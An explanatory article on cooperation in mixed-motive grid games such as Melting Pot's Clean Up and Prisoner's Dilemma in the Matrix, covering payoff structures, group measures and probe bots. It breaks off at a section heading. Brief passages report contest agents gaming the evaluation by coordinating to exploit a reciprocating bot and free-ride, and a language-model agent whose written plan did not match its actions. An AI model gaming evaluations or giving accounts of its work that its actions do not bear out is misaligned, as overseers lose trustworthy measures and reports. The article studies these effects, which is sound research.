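# Cooperative behaviours in mixed-motive grid environments: reciprocity, sanctioning, convention following and coalition formation

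## What are mixed-motive grid environments, and which behaviours are expected in them?

Mixed-motive grid environments are small two-dimensional computer games in which several artificial agents move around a shared map and collect objects that give them reward. The agents' interests only partly align. For example, all of them benefit if apples keep growing, but each benefits most when others do the work needed for that. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of several programs that learn by trial and error in one environment, use these games to study whether and how agents cooperate. They look for agents that return favours, punish freeloaders, follow shared conventions, form coalitions or stay out of one another's territory.

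*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts multi-agent problems by their rewards. In a cooperative problem every agent receives the same reward, while in a competitive one the rewards add up to zero, so one agent's gain is another's loss. In a mixed-motive game each agent has its own reward and has reasons both to cooperate and to compete. These games include social dilemmas, in which each player is tempted to do something that leaves everyone worse off if all do it, such as overusing a shared resource or leaving a shared task to others. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) adds bargaining problems, in which several agreements would benefit everyone but the players differ over which one to adopt.

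### Agents on a grid

Melting Pot, a collection of such games that DeepMind released in 2021, set conventions that several later collections follow. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes the shared rules of the expanded second version, which has more than fifty games. An agent sees a window of 11 by 11 cells, with nine rows ahead of it, one row behind and five columns to either side. It can step forward or back, sidestep left or right, and turn left or right. In many of the games, it can also fire beams ahead of it. One beam cleans polluted water, another replants a berry bush, and a zapping beam freezes, fines or removes the player it hits, depending on the game. Rewards come from simple events, such as eating an apple, which is worth 1.

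Agents start without knowing the rules and have to discover them by exploring (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*). An agent's policy, the rule by which it picks an action from what it has observed, is usually a neural network, and its choices are close to random at first. The learning algorithm then shifts the policy towards actions that led to more reward. In Melting Pot's benchmark runs, each agent trained for a billion steps.

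None of these actions is called "cooperate". An agent takes dozens of steps and beam shots to reach the river and clean it, and an observer decides afterwards whether to call that sequence cooperative. The setting is now used with a kind of agent it was not built for. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the 11-by-11 view and extends two of the same games, but language models choose the moves.

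### The formal model

The standard model is the partially observable Markov game. It consists of

- N players;
- a set S of states, each a complete description of the map at one moment;
- an observation function O, where O(s, i) is the part of state s that player i sees;
- a set of actions for each player;
- a transition function T, which gives the probability of every possible next state once all players have acted;
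- a reward function for each player, which depends on the state and on what everybody did.

At time t the game is in state s. Player i observes O(s, i), and its policy π assigns a probability to each available action. All players act at once. Their joint action and the state s determine the probability of each possible next state and the reward each player receives. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the joint action. "Partially observable" means that a player may see only part of the state, so a policy in Melting Pot can use past observations as well as the present one. Without that memory, an agent could not respond to a theft it saw ten steps ago unless the theft had left a visible mark on the map.

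A player whose rewards at successive steps are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on learns to raise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts what comes later. Agapiou and colleagues used γ = 0.99. At that rate a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its face value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1 per cent. Episodes last 1,000 steps or more in many of the games, so a loss that falls late in an episode barely enters the sum that an agent maximises near the start.

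### From single choices to policies

The games take their central problem from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously make a single choice to cooperate or defect. Defecting means seeking private gain at the other's expense. If both cooperate, each receives the reward R, and if both defect, each receives the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector receives the temptation payoff T and the cooperator receives the sucker's payoff S.

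*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) calls such a game a social dilemma when R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and when players have at least one of two motives to defect, greed or fear. Greed is a motive when exploiting a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating with it (T > R). Fear is a motive when defecting against a defector gives a higher payoff than being exploited by it (P > S). The condition 2R > T + S excludes games in which the players would do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating. The paper's three textbook cases show greed alone, fear alone, and both together.

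| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T > R)? | Fear (P > S)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Yes, 4 > 3 | No, 0 < 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | No, 3 < 4 | Yes, 1 > 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Yes, 4 > 3 | Yes, 1 > 0 |

In Chicken, a player whose partner cooperates gets a payoff of 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, cooperating gives 1 and defecting gives 0, so fear that the partner will defect is no reason to defect. In Stag Hunt, a player whose partner cooperates gets 4 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. But if the partner defects, cooperating gives 0 and defecting gives 1, so a player that doubts its partner has reason to defect to be safe. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does.

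Leibo and colleagues thought this model left out too much. In real life, cooperation takes time and comes in degrees. People see only part of what others are doing, and one party can watch the other begin to act and adjust. Leibo and colleagues therefore applied the labels "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies instead of single actions.

Their procedure starts with a measurable behaviour, such as how often an agent fires at its rival. Policies below one threshold count as cooperative and policies above a second, higher one count as defecting. Those in between get neither label. The experimenter then runs every pairing of cooperators and defectors and averages each side's return, which is the total reward an agent collects in an episode. These averages are the values of R, S, T and P. If they satisfy the inequalities above, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

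A table of payoffs becomes unwieldy with more than two players. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, replaced it with a Schelling diagram, a pair of curves that show what one player earns by cooperating and what it earns by defecting, for each possible number of cooperating co-players. The group faces a sequential social dilemma under three conditions:

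- each player earns more when all cooperate than when all defect;
- each earns more when all cooperate than it would as a cooperator among defectors;
- the curve for defection lies above the curve for cooperation when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or in both regions.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew these curves for nine grid games in *SocialJax*. Their cooperators were agents trained on a reward shared by the whole group, and their defectors were agents trained on their own individual rewards. In the river-cleaning game Clean Up, the curves showed greed. Apples grew only when at least three agents were cleaning, and once enough others were cleaning, an agent earned more by not joining them. The apple-picking game Commons Harvest showed fear, because an agent earned more by holding back if everyone else did, but more by grabbing apples if some did not. Their spatial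 version of the Prisoner's Dilemma showed mainly greed, although the classic payoff matrix has both motives. These results depend on both the map and the policies chosen to represent cooperation and defection, so a different pair of policies could yield different curves.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

In 2017, Leibo and colleagues tested their definition on two games they designed. The players were self-interested learners. Each learned only from its own reward and treated the other as part of the environment.

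In Gathering, two agents collect apples that grow back after a delay. Either agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Firing earns no reward, and its only benefit is that the shooter can collect apples without competition while the rival is gone. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often when apples were scarce or the removal lasted a long time, and rarely when apples were plentiful. Most of the settings that qualified as a dilemma had the payoff structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

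In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves hunting a moving prey, and a capture earns more reward if both wolves are close by. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for joint captures was larger, or when a partner could be farther away and still count as present. They learned two ways of doing this. Either they met first and then hunted together, or whichever wolf found the prey waited for its partner. Depending on the settings, the payoffs matched Chicken, Stag Hunt or the Prisoner's Dilemma.

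Giving agents larger neural networks made them defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues argue that the extra capacity helps agents learn whichever behaviour is harder. In Gathering this is defection, because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples in peace, while in Wolfpack it is cooperation, because hunting together is harder than hunting alone. A payoff matrix does not capture this difference, since both games can reduce to the same matrix, which is a good argument for studying such dilemmas on a map. Agents on a grid may therefore fail to cooperate because they have not mastered the necessary skill, even when the incentives favour cooperation.

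### Five games that recur

Later work mostly uses larger groups, and five games from Melting Pot come up again and again.

*Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena* puts eight agents on a map with green tokens, which stand for cooperation, and red tokens, which stand for defection. When one agent hits another with an interaction beam, both receive rewards according to a Prisoner's Dilemma, based on the tokens each has collected. Agents can therefore choose their partners as well as their strategies.

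In *Clean Up*, seven agents eat apples from an orchard, and the apples grow only while a nearby river stays clean enough. Cleaning the river earns no reward and takes an agent away from the apples, so each agent has an incentive to free ride, which means eating the apples while leaving the cleaning to others.

Agents in *Commons Harvest* can keep the apples growing without any upkeep, as long as they limit how many they pick. Apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch never recovers once agents have picked it bare. One version has an open map, while two others place apples in rooms that a single agent can defend in one version and a pair can defend in the other.

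*Allelopathic Harvest* has sixteen agents and berries in three colours. Berries of a given colour ripen faster when more of the bushes are that colour, so the group eats better if it replants the field in a single colour. But half the agents earn double for red berries and the other half earn double for green, and replanting takes time that an agent could spend eating.

In *Territory: Rooms*, nine agents start in separate rooms and earn reward from walls they have painted in their own colour. They can break through and take a neighbour's walls, but they risk permanently ruining those walls and leaving their own undefended.

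Hughes and colleagues, who introduced Clean Up, distinguish two kinds of dilemma. Clean Up is a public goods dilemma, in which someone must make a personal sacrifice to provide something that benefits everyone. In a commons dilemma, such as Commons Harvest, everyone must forgo a personal benefit to preserve a shared resource. Allelopathic Harvest combines a public good with disagreement over which version of it to provide.

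The effect of the zapping beam also differs between games. One hit removes a player for 50 steps in Melting Pot's Clean Up and freezes it for 25 in Allelopathic Harvest, while two hits in Territory remove it for the rest of the episode. Zapping a neighbour twice in Territory therefore eliminates a competitor, whether or not it also serves as punishment.

### The catalogue of expected behaviours

For the 2023 Melting Pot contest, research teams trained agents on four of these games, all but Commons Harvest. Trivedi and colleagues listed the behaviours that each of the four might bring out. The table below groups their list by behaviour. They only named the behaviours, so the last column describes each one as something an observer could record.

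| Behaviour | Games | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Prisoner's Dilemma, Clean Up, Territory | An agent cooperates more after others have cooperated and less after they have defected |
| Deception | Prisoner's Dilemma | An agent shows one course of action in a co-player's view, then switches and profits from the co-player's response |
| Teaching | Prisoner's Dilemma | An agent gives up reward now in a way that changes what a co-player does later |
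| Sanctioning | Prisoner's Dilemma, Clean Up | An agent imposes a cost on another, or gives it a benefit, in response to what it did |
| Coalition formation | Prisoner's Dilemma, Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest | Some of the players act together and treat outsiders differently |
| Resource sharing | Clean Up, Territory | An agent leaves apples or walls to others that it could have taken |
| Convention following | Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest | An agent does what most others do, and does something else in a group with another habit |
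| Stubbornness | Allelopathic Harvest | An agent goes on planting its own colour after most others have settled on a different one |
| Bargaining | Allelopathic Harvest | Agents with opposed tastes adjust their planting to one another until one colour or a compromise prevails |
| Territoriality | Territory | An agent keeps to one area and drives off those who enter |
| Resisting temptation | Territory | An agent passes up a neighbour's undefended walls |

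The listed behaviours are the designers' expectations, not findings. The list's original heading is "Potential Emergent Behaviours", and the accompanying text describes behaviours that the games "are expected to elicit". The caption leaves out "are expected to", which makes the list easy to mistake for results. It also labels all the behaviours cooperative, though they include deception.

Agapiou and colleagues are more cautious about a similar chart in *Melting Pot 2.0*, offering it only as "a rough guide" and warning readers not to take it for a serious classification. The chart in the first Melting Pot paper carries the same warning, and a comparison with the contest's list supports it. The earlier chart associates Allelopathic Harvest with deception and Territory with stubbornness, but the contest's list contains neither pairing. The earlier chart also covers Commons Harvest, listing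 reciprocity and fair sharing for the open map and property for the maps with rooms.

Several of the names for these behaviours overlap. An agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma game that defects in response to defection is reciprocating. It is also sanctioning, because its response reduces the other player's reward. If the other player cooperates from then on, an observer might also call the response teaching.

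The contest's designers also built reciprocity into some of the background bots, the pre-trained co-players that the agents under test had never met. "Grim reciprocators" cooperate until others have defected against them a set number of times, then defect for good. In Clean Up, "suspicious reciprocators" don't clean the river until at least three other players are cleaning it. The designers produced these behaviours with special rewards and, where those weren't enough, with scripts that switch the bot from one trained routine to another when a given event occurs. The bots show that reciprocity is possible under the rules, but not that an agent learning only from its own reward will develop it.

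## How can an observer tell which behaviour an agent has learned?

An observer can rarely tell from an agent's score which behaviour it has learned, because different behaviours can earn the same reward. Suppose seven agents in Clean Up eat many apples. They may be reciprocating, each cleaning the river as long as it sees others clean. Two of them may be cleaning no matter what the rest do. Some may be removing rivals with the beam and eating the apples those rivals would have taken. Or the episode may have gone well by chance.

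Chance is the easiest explanation to rule out because the experimenter can repeat the test, but repetition alone can't distinguish between the other explanations. Trivedi and colleagues ran 4 episodes per scenario while teams were developing their contest entries and 80 for the final ranking.

### Schelling diagrams

To draw a Schelling diagram, a researcher needs policies that reliably cooperate and policies that reliably defect. Games of this size are too large to derive such policies by hand, so Hughes and colleagues trained them in altered versions of their games. In Clean Up, they removed some agents' ability to clean, so those agents could only free ride, and gave the others a small reward for the group's success. In their apple-harvesting game, they made cooperators by preventing some agents from picking apples where few were left.

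The researcher then mixes the policies in every proportion and averages the returns. R_c(k) is the average return of a cooperator when k players in total cooperate, and R_d(k) is the average return of a defector. If ℓ of a player's co-players cooperate, the player can expect R_c(ℓ + 1) by cooperating and R_d(ℓ) by defecting. The diagram plots these two curves against ℓ.

Here is an invented case with five players:

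| Co-players who cooperate | Return from cooperating | Return from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 20 | 30 |

An agent earns 10 more by defecting when all four others cooperate, so greed is a motive to defect. Fear is not, because an agent earns 3 more by cooperating when nobody else does. The game is still a social dilemma, because everyone does better if all cooperate (20 each) than if all defect (2 each). Guo and colleagues found this pattern in OpenCleanup, the version of Clean Up in OpenSocialJax. A lone cleaner earned more than it would have by defecting like the rest, since apples grow only if someone cleans. Their players were copies of one language model, GPT-6 Luna, and they told some copies to care about the whole group and others to care only about their own score. The selfish copies were free to clean, so a "defector" in this diagram is a player told to care only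 about its own score, whereas in the diagram for Hughes and colleagues' Clean Up it is a player that cannot clean.

The two policies can be something other than cooperation and defection. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) compared agents that fire a beam at others with agents that don't, in an early version of Commons Harvest. After 3,000 training episodes, an agent earned a higher return by firing, however many others did not fire. If each agent could choose only between these two policies, all would fire, yet the average return was highest when seven agents did not fire. After 500 episodes, by contrast, each additional non-firing agent had lowered everyone else's returns. A diagram therefore describes the incentives at one stage of training, and they can change as training continues.

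A Schelling diagram also cannot represent a reciprocator, such as an agent that cleans only when others clean. This agent fits neither the cooperator curve nor the defector curve, and averaging over whole episodes discards the order of events that would identify it. Schelling diagrams can show that a game is a dilemma for the policies chosen, but they are weak evidence of what an agent has learned in the unaltered game.

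### Four measures of a group

Perolat and colleagues also proposed four measures of how a group fares. Take N agents in an episode of T steps, and let Rᵢ be the return of agent i. Averaged over episodes, the measures are:

- **Efficiency**, the group's total reward per step: U = (R₁ + … + R_N) / T.
- **Equality**, which is 1 when all returns are the same: E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ).
- **Sustainability**, the average time at which agents collect reward: S = (t₁ + … + t_N) / N, where tᵢ is the average step at which agent i is rewarded.
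- **Peace**, the average number of agents in play: P = (NT − Z) / T, where Z is the number of steps that all agents together spend out of the game after a hit from the beam.

Suppose four agents play for 1,000 steps. Two of them eat 40 apples each, on average at step 500. The other two eat 10 each, on average at step 200, and each spends 250 steps out of the game. Efficiency is 100 / 1,000 = 0.1. Four pairs of agents differ by 30 apples, and the double sum in the equality formula includes each pair twice, so it comes to 4 × 30 × 2 = 240. Equality is 1 − 240 / (2 × 4 × 100) = 0.7. Sustainability is (500 + 500 + 200 + 200) / 4 = 350, and peace is (4,000 − 500) / 1,000 = 3.5.

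Agents that eat at a steady rate throughout an episode of this length have a sustainability of about 500, so a value of 350 means that some of them found most of their food early. Equality is lowest when one agent takes everything. The formula then gives 1/N, which is 0.25 for four agents, so a value of 0.3 in a group of four is close to the worst possible. Leibo and colleagues put this minimum at 0 in the first Melting Pot paper, but their formula, which is almost the same, also gives 1/N. Their version sets negative returns to zero before comparing them, which is sensible in games with fines because the total in the denominator could otherwise be zero or negative.

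The measures describe outcomes but don't identify their causes. In the example, the two poorer agents might have lost their 250 steps as punishment for overpicking or because richer neighbours wanted their apples, and peace is 3.5 in both cases. In the commons experiment for which Perolat and colleagues devised the measures, efficiency and sustainability rose while peace fell, because agents kept removing one another and so fewer were left to pick apples. Anyone who looked only at the sustainability curve might have concluded that the agents had learned restraint.

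### Counting who does the work

None of the four measures records who cleaned the river. For that, Guo and colleagues calculate an effective number of cleaners,

1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²),

where sᵢ is agent i's share of all the waste tiles that the team cleared. If five agents have a share of 0.2 each, the sum of squares is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 and the effective number is 5. With shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the sum is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, and the effective number is about 1.9. Four agents cleaned, but one did most of the work.

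A fall in the number of agents that clean can mean that agents have started to free ride, or that they have divided the labour sensibly. Guo and colleagues therefore also track the total amount of cleaning. They take the fall as a sign of specialisation if total cleaning and returns stay steady, and as a sign of free riding if both drop.

The group's total return is a reasonable first test, but a high total can hide exploitation. In one trial, a GPT-6 Luna agent cleared 49 tiles and ate nothing, while a teammate ate 39 apples without entering the river. To detect such an arrangement, an observer has to compare each agent's return with its share of the cleaning.

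The shares have two further limits. They are calculated over a whole trial, so five agents that take turns cleaning get the same value as five that clean side by side. They also count only tiles turned into clean water. In OpenCleanup, dark waste has to become lighter before anyone can clear it, so an agent that spends the trial lightening waste for others has a share of zero.

### Probing agents with bots

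To find out what an agent responds to, an experimenter has to change how the other agents behave and see whether the agent's own behaviour changes too. Melting Pot's scenarios do this by placing the agents under test, called focal agents, among background bots whose behaviour the designers chose.

To make such a bot, Leibo and colleagues first specify the behaviour. The game's software registers events, such as an agent eating an apple or zapping a neighbour, and they can reward the bot for those that fit the behaviour. This makes the bot's task far easier than that of a focal agent, which learns only from the image on its screen and the game's own rewards. Some bots also train alongside agents that pursue the ordinary reward, so that they have met co-players resembling the focal agents.

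A single reward is often too crude to train conditional behaviour, such as cleaning only when others clean, so the designers use "puppets". A puppet's neural network receives the image and a goal, which is a code for the event it should pursue. The goal determines how much weight the network gives each of several policies when choosing an action. During training the goal changes at random intervals, and the puppet earns reward for following the current one. After training, a short hand-written script sets the goal. A conditional cleaner's script, for example, picks cleaning or eating according to what the other players are doing.

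As a final quality check, the designers run 10 to 30 episodes in which the candidate bot plays with other fixed bots, both familiar and unfamiliar, and they reject it if it fails to pursue the event it trained for. This catches bots that never learned the intended behaviour. It gives less assurance about how a bot will act alongside focal agents unlike any it has met, so an experimenter should log the actions of the bots as well as those of the focal agents.

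In resident mode, the focal agents are the majority, and the evaluation tests whether the cooperation they developed among themselves continues when a few unfamiliar bots are present. In visitor mode, they are the minority, and it tests whether they adapt to the majority's behaviour without retraining. Visitor mode usually shows more clearly how an agent responds to others, because most of the other agents it observes are bots.

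The first Melting Pot paper added a universalisation test, in which copies of a single policy fill every player slot. In Clean Up, a policy that always free rides does badly because the river stays dirty, and one that always cleans does badly because nobody eats. The test also exposes specialised agents that depend on a particular partner to do the rest.

A scenario's score is the average return of the focal agents alone, so they can raise it in ways that lower the bots' returns. Trivedi and colleagues found that contest teams with high focal returns often left the bots with low ones. Reporting the bots' returns beside the focal agents' is an easy way to detect this.

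### The nine Clean Up scenarios

Agapiou and colleagues built nine scenarios for Clean Up, each with seven players.

| Scenario | Focal agents | Bots | What the bots do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | Spend much of their time cleaning and rarely eat, whatever the visitors do |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | Eat and never clean |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | Clean for 200 steps, then eat for 200, and so on |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | The same, but starting with 200 steps of eating |
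| 4 | 6 | 1 | Cleans when at least two others are cleaning |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | Clean when at least three others are cleaning |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | Cleans when at least three others are cleaning |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | Follow the same rule as in scenarios 5 and 6 |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | Follows the rule of scenario 4, but begins by cleaning for at least 200 steps |

The first Melting Pot paper used similar names but different numbers. Its turn-takers switched every 250 steps, its ordinary reciprocator needed only one other cleaner, and its "suspicious" reciprocators needed two. Results from the two versions are not directly comparable.

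The focal agent might be a free rider, which never cleans; an unconditional cleaner, which spends a fixed part of its time cleaning, whatever happens; or a reciprocator, which cleans while enough others clean and stops when they stop. The table below lists how much cleaning each would do. These amounts are predicted, not measured, from the definitions above and the bots' rules.

| Bots | Free rider | Unconditional cleaner | Reciprocator |
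|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists (0) | None | Usual amount | Much |
| Free riders (1) | None | Usual amount | Less, unless the focal agents keep one another going |
| Turn-takers (2, 3) | None | Usual amount throughout | Much while the bots clean, little while they eat |
| Conditional cleaners (4 to 7) | None | Usual amount | Much if enough players start, otherwise none |
| Conditional cleaner that starts by cleaning (8) | None | Usual amount | As in 4, but more likely to start |

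The three kinds of agent are easiest to tell apart when they play with the turn-taking bots. A free rider's cleaning stays at zero and an unconditional cleaner's stays level, while a reciprocator's rises and falls with the bots' 200-step cycle. Scenarios 2 and 3 run that cycle in opposite orders, which helps to rule out an agent that merely tends to clean early in an episode. Such an agent would clean early in both scenarios, but a reciprocator would start cleaning early in scenario 2 and late in scenario 3. The state of the river is also unlikely to explain the reciprocator's pattern. The river gets dirtier while the bots are eating, so an agent that reacted only to dirt would tend to clean then, when a reciprocator would stop.

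Comparing altruists with free riders is less conclusive. The four focal agents in scenario 1 see one another as well as the bots, so four reciprocators might keep each other cleaning despite three idle bots, and would then look like unconditional cleaners.

The conditional cleaners mainly test whether the focal agents will clean first. In scenario 4, a group of reciprocators may wait for the bot while the bot waits for them, which would look like free riding. In scenario 8, the bot starts by cleaning. If the same focal agents clean in scenario 8 but not in scenario 4, they were probably willing to cooperate but needed someone else to start. Failure in both scenarios does not prove that they are free riders, because some agents clean only after two or three others do, and a single bot is not enough to start them.

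An observer needs to record when each agent cleans, because scores alone can be misleading. In several scenarios, other behaviours score higher than reciprocity. With altruists, focal agents score highest by eating and not cleaning the river, so free riders should outscore reciprocators. With turn-takers, an efficient group has some focal agents cleaning while the bots eat, which is the reverse of what a reciprocator does. High scores in scenarios 0, 2 and 3 would suggest that the agents adapted well to the bots, but would be evidence against reciprocity as the explanation.

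Low scores are ambiguous too. In scenario 1, four free riders should earn little because nobody would clean, but a group of cleaners can also do badly if the bots reach the apples first. Self-interested agents that Agapiou and colleagues trained directly on that scenario did no better than agents acting at random.

Scenario 7 is the clearest example of how agents can score highly without continuing to cooperate. Once all five bots are cleaning, each has four cleaning neighbours, one more than it needs to continue, so the two focal agents can eat for the rest of the episode. Agapiou and colleagues note that the focal agents can safely free ride after a single early contribution. However, they say that at least three focal agents must make that contribution, and the scenario has only two. Two would be enough under the threshold in the first Melting Pot paper, so the number may be a mistake,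 and anyone using the scenario should check what makes the bots start cleaning.

Contest entrants exploited a similar weakness in practice. Trivedi and colleagues describe focal agents (the agents under test) that lined up at set places on the map to recognise one another. These agents then got a reciprocating bot to start cleaning and switched to eating apples full time, using the bot's reciprocity to avoid the work.

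### Removing an action

An observer who suspects that an action sustains a behaviour can train new agents without that action. Perolat and colleagues did this with the beam in their commons game. Agents without the beam often exhausted the apples before the episode ended, and their sustainability finished considerably lower than that of agents that could fire it. This comparison is much stronger evidence than a correlation between firing and full apple patches, because the two groups differed by design only in whether they could fire.

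The comparison still doesn't explain why agents fired. Removing the beam takes away punishment, defence of a territory and simple competition, any of which could have kept the apples from running out. It also changes how agents learn, so the new agents may differ from the old ones in ways that have little to do with the beam. Disabling the beam after training would test only whether the agents' current behaviour depends on it.

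Researchers can narrow the possibilities by changing which agents can take an action. Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents, and that agent used it to keep the others out of one part of the map. This makes it more plausible that agents use the beam to defend territory, though an agent may behave differently when its neighbours can fire back.

### Watching episodes

Watching recordings is the least formal method, and it has caught errors that were not apparent from the scores. In Coins, a two-player game in Melting Pot, each player has a colour. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. When Agapiou and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the worst agent had 0 and the best had 1, all their trained agents seemed to do well, because the agent that moved at random had done so badly. When the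 researchers watched the trained agents play, they saw that none had learned to cooperate.

Recordings also show how agents reached a result. In a video of Territory from the contest, two focal agents eliminate the only bot near them and then share the land peacefully. The returns show only that the pair did well, and the second half of the video alone would look like resource sharing. The full recording shows that the two agents cooperated as a coalition at an outsider's expense.

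Watching episodes can mislead observers because they choose which ones to watch and readily see intentions in moving figures. A clip can show that a behaviour occurred once. To show that it is typical, observers need a rule for recognising it, such as "fires within ten steps of seeing a neighbour take the last apple in a patch", and must count how often it occurs across many episodes that nobody selected.

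Language-model agents can also record their conclusions and intentions in writing. In OpenSocialJax, agents kept notes from one trial to the next, and Guo and colleagues use these notes to explain why cleaning declined. One agent, for example, wrote that it could rely on others to clean while it harvested. Such notes can suggest a motive that counting tiles would not reveal, but an observer needs to check them against the agent's actions. After the second trial of one game, an agent running GLM-5.3-Flash planned to make a cleaning tool quickly and clear a particular stretch of the river, but it cleared no waste in the third trial.

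## Do agents learn to return cooperation and defection?

When agents each learn only from their own rewards, they usually end up defecting in games built on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Direct reciprocity, in which an agent treats a partner as that partner has treated it, has mostly appeared after researchers changed the rewards, the learning rule or the training partners. Melting Pot's most direct test of reciprocity is *Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix*, where the reward from each encounter depends on what the two players have collected.

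### From items to payoffs

In Agapiou and colleagues' game, each player starts with one green item and one red item and collects more while moving around the map. Players see only their own inventory. When one player hits another with the interaction beam, the game turns each inventory into a mixed strategy, in which the probability of cooperating is the green share of the items and the probability of defecting is the red share. Each player then receives the average payoff from playing these two strategies against each other in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. Both players then leave the map for a while and return with one item of each colour.

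Suppose two players have each picked up three green items. Each now holds four green and one red, and so cooperates with probability 0.8. Both cooperate with probability 0.64, which pays 3. A given player defects alone with probability 0.16, which pays 5, and cooperates alone with the same probability, which pays nothing. Both defect with probability 0.04, which pays 1. The player's reward is therefore 1.92 + 0.80 + 0.04 = 2.76. The same sum gives its reward for the other combinations:

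| Player's own items | Partner holds 4 green, 1 red | Partner holds 1 green, 4 red |
|---|---|---|
| 4 green, 1 red | 2.76 | 0.84 |
| 1 green, 4 red | 3.84 | 1.56 |

The game is still a dilemma despite the mixing. A player earns more with red items whatever its partner holds, but two green collectors earn more than two red ones. Players who take turns exploiting each other also earn less than two green collectors, since 3.84 + 0.84 is less than twice 2.76.

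If p is the player's green share and q its partner's, the reward is

1 + 4q − p − pq.

For any fixed q, a player earns more by lowering p. But a rise in q increases the player's reward by 4 − p per unit, which is always more than the 1 + q per unit it gains by lowering p. A player can also use the formula to work out q from its own inventory and reward, so it can tell how cooperative its partner was even if it never saw what the partner picked up.

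### One partner or seven

The game has two versions. In *Repeated*, two players meet repeatedly, and each encounter removes them from the map for 5 steps. *Arena* has eight players, and each encounter removes its participants for 50 steps. A player chooses a partner by firing the beam at them, and the player it hits cannot refuse.

The difference matters because retaliation deters defection only if it comes soon enough. If a partner copies whatever the player did last time, a single defection with the inventories above gains 3.84 − 2.76 = 1.08 at once and loses 2.76 − 0.84 = 1.92 at the next meeting. At the discount factor of 0.99 per step that Agapiou and colleagues used, the later loss outweighs the gain only if the two meet again within about 57 steps.

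Trained agents in *Repeated* usually have more than 50 encounters per episode. Episodes average about 2,000 steps, so the agents meet at least every 40 steps or so. After discounting, a loss of 1.92 that far ahead still counts as 1.28, which is enough to make cooperation worthwhile. In *Arena*, an agent that divides its encounters evenly among seven co-players waits at least 350 steps to meet the same one again, and the discounted loss falls below 0.06. Two agents that always sought each other out could meet just soon enough for cooperation to be worthwhile.

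An agent in *Arena* also has to remember which of the seven cheated it. It could judge a stranger by how the stranger treats third parties, but that is reputation rather than direct reciprocity. An agent trained with this discount also has little reason to fear revenge from any particular victim, so a failure to reciprocate in *Arena* is weaker evidence that the agent lacks social skill than the same failure in *Repeated*.

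### What the test bots reward

Agapiou and colleagues wrote ten scenarios for the two-player version, each with one focal agent and one bot. The last column of the table applies to a focal agent that knows which bot it faces.

| Bot | What it does | Most profitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Collects mainly green, whatever happens | Defect throughout |
| Defector | Collects mainly red, whatever happens | Defect throughout |
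| One-strike grim trigger | Cooperates until its partner defects once, then defects for good | Cooperate |
| Two-strike grim trigger | The same, but allows one defection | Defect once, otherwise cooperate |
| Tit-for-tat | Copies its partner's last choice | Cooperate |
| Noisy tit-for-tat | The same, but sometimes defects unprompted | Cooperate and overlook the lapses |
| Turncoat | Cooperates for a while, then defects, whatever its partner does | Defect throughout |
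| Reforming defector | Defects until punished, then plays tit-for-tat, with lapses in one version | Defect until it reforms, then cooperate |

The focal agent does not know whether it faces a one-strike or a two-strike bot. Defecting once to find out gains 1.08 against a two-strike bot, but against a one-strike bot it loses 1.20 in every later encounter, because both sides then defect for the rest of the episode. With dozens of encounters left, the agent should expect to do better by cooperating first and defecting only in response.

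Because tit-for-tat players strictly copy each other, a single accidental defection can leave two of them taking turns defecting, and each then averages 2.34 per encounter instead of 2.76. The noisy bot regularly defects by accident, so the focal agent has to leave some defections unpunished.

The reforming defector tests whether an agent can return to cooperation. Punishing this bot sacrifices no immediate reward, because defecting is also the best immediate reply to a defector. An agent that always defects will therefore incidentally punish the bot into reforming. The agent will then earn 1.56 per encounter indefinitely, because it never offers the cooperation that the bot would now return.

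Doing well in a single scenario does not show that an agent reciprocates, because an unconditional cooperator does well with the grim-trigger bots and an unconditional defector does as well as possible with the pure defector. An agent that does well with both kinds of bot must be responding to something its partner does.

In one arena scenario, three focal agents visit five grim-trigger bots that tolerate one, two or three defections, or "strikes". Once a bot has received its last permitted strike, it defects in every later encounter, even with players that never defected against it. Other bots then count those defections as strikes. A single early defection can therefore spread through a group of one-strike bots, and a focal agent that appears to be treated badly may have started the defections itself.

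### Why independent learners settle on defection

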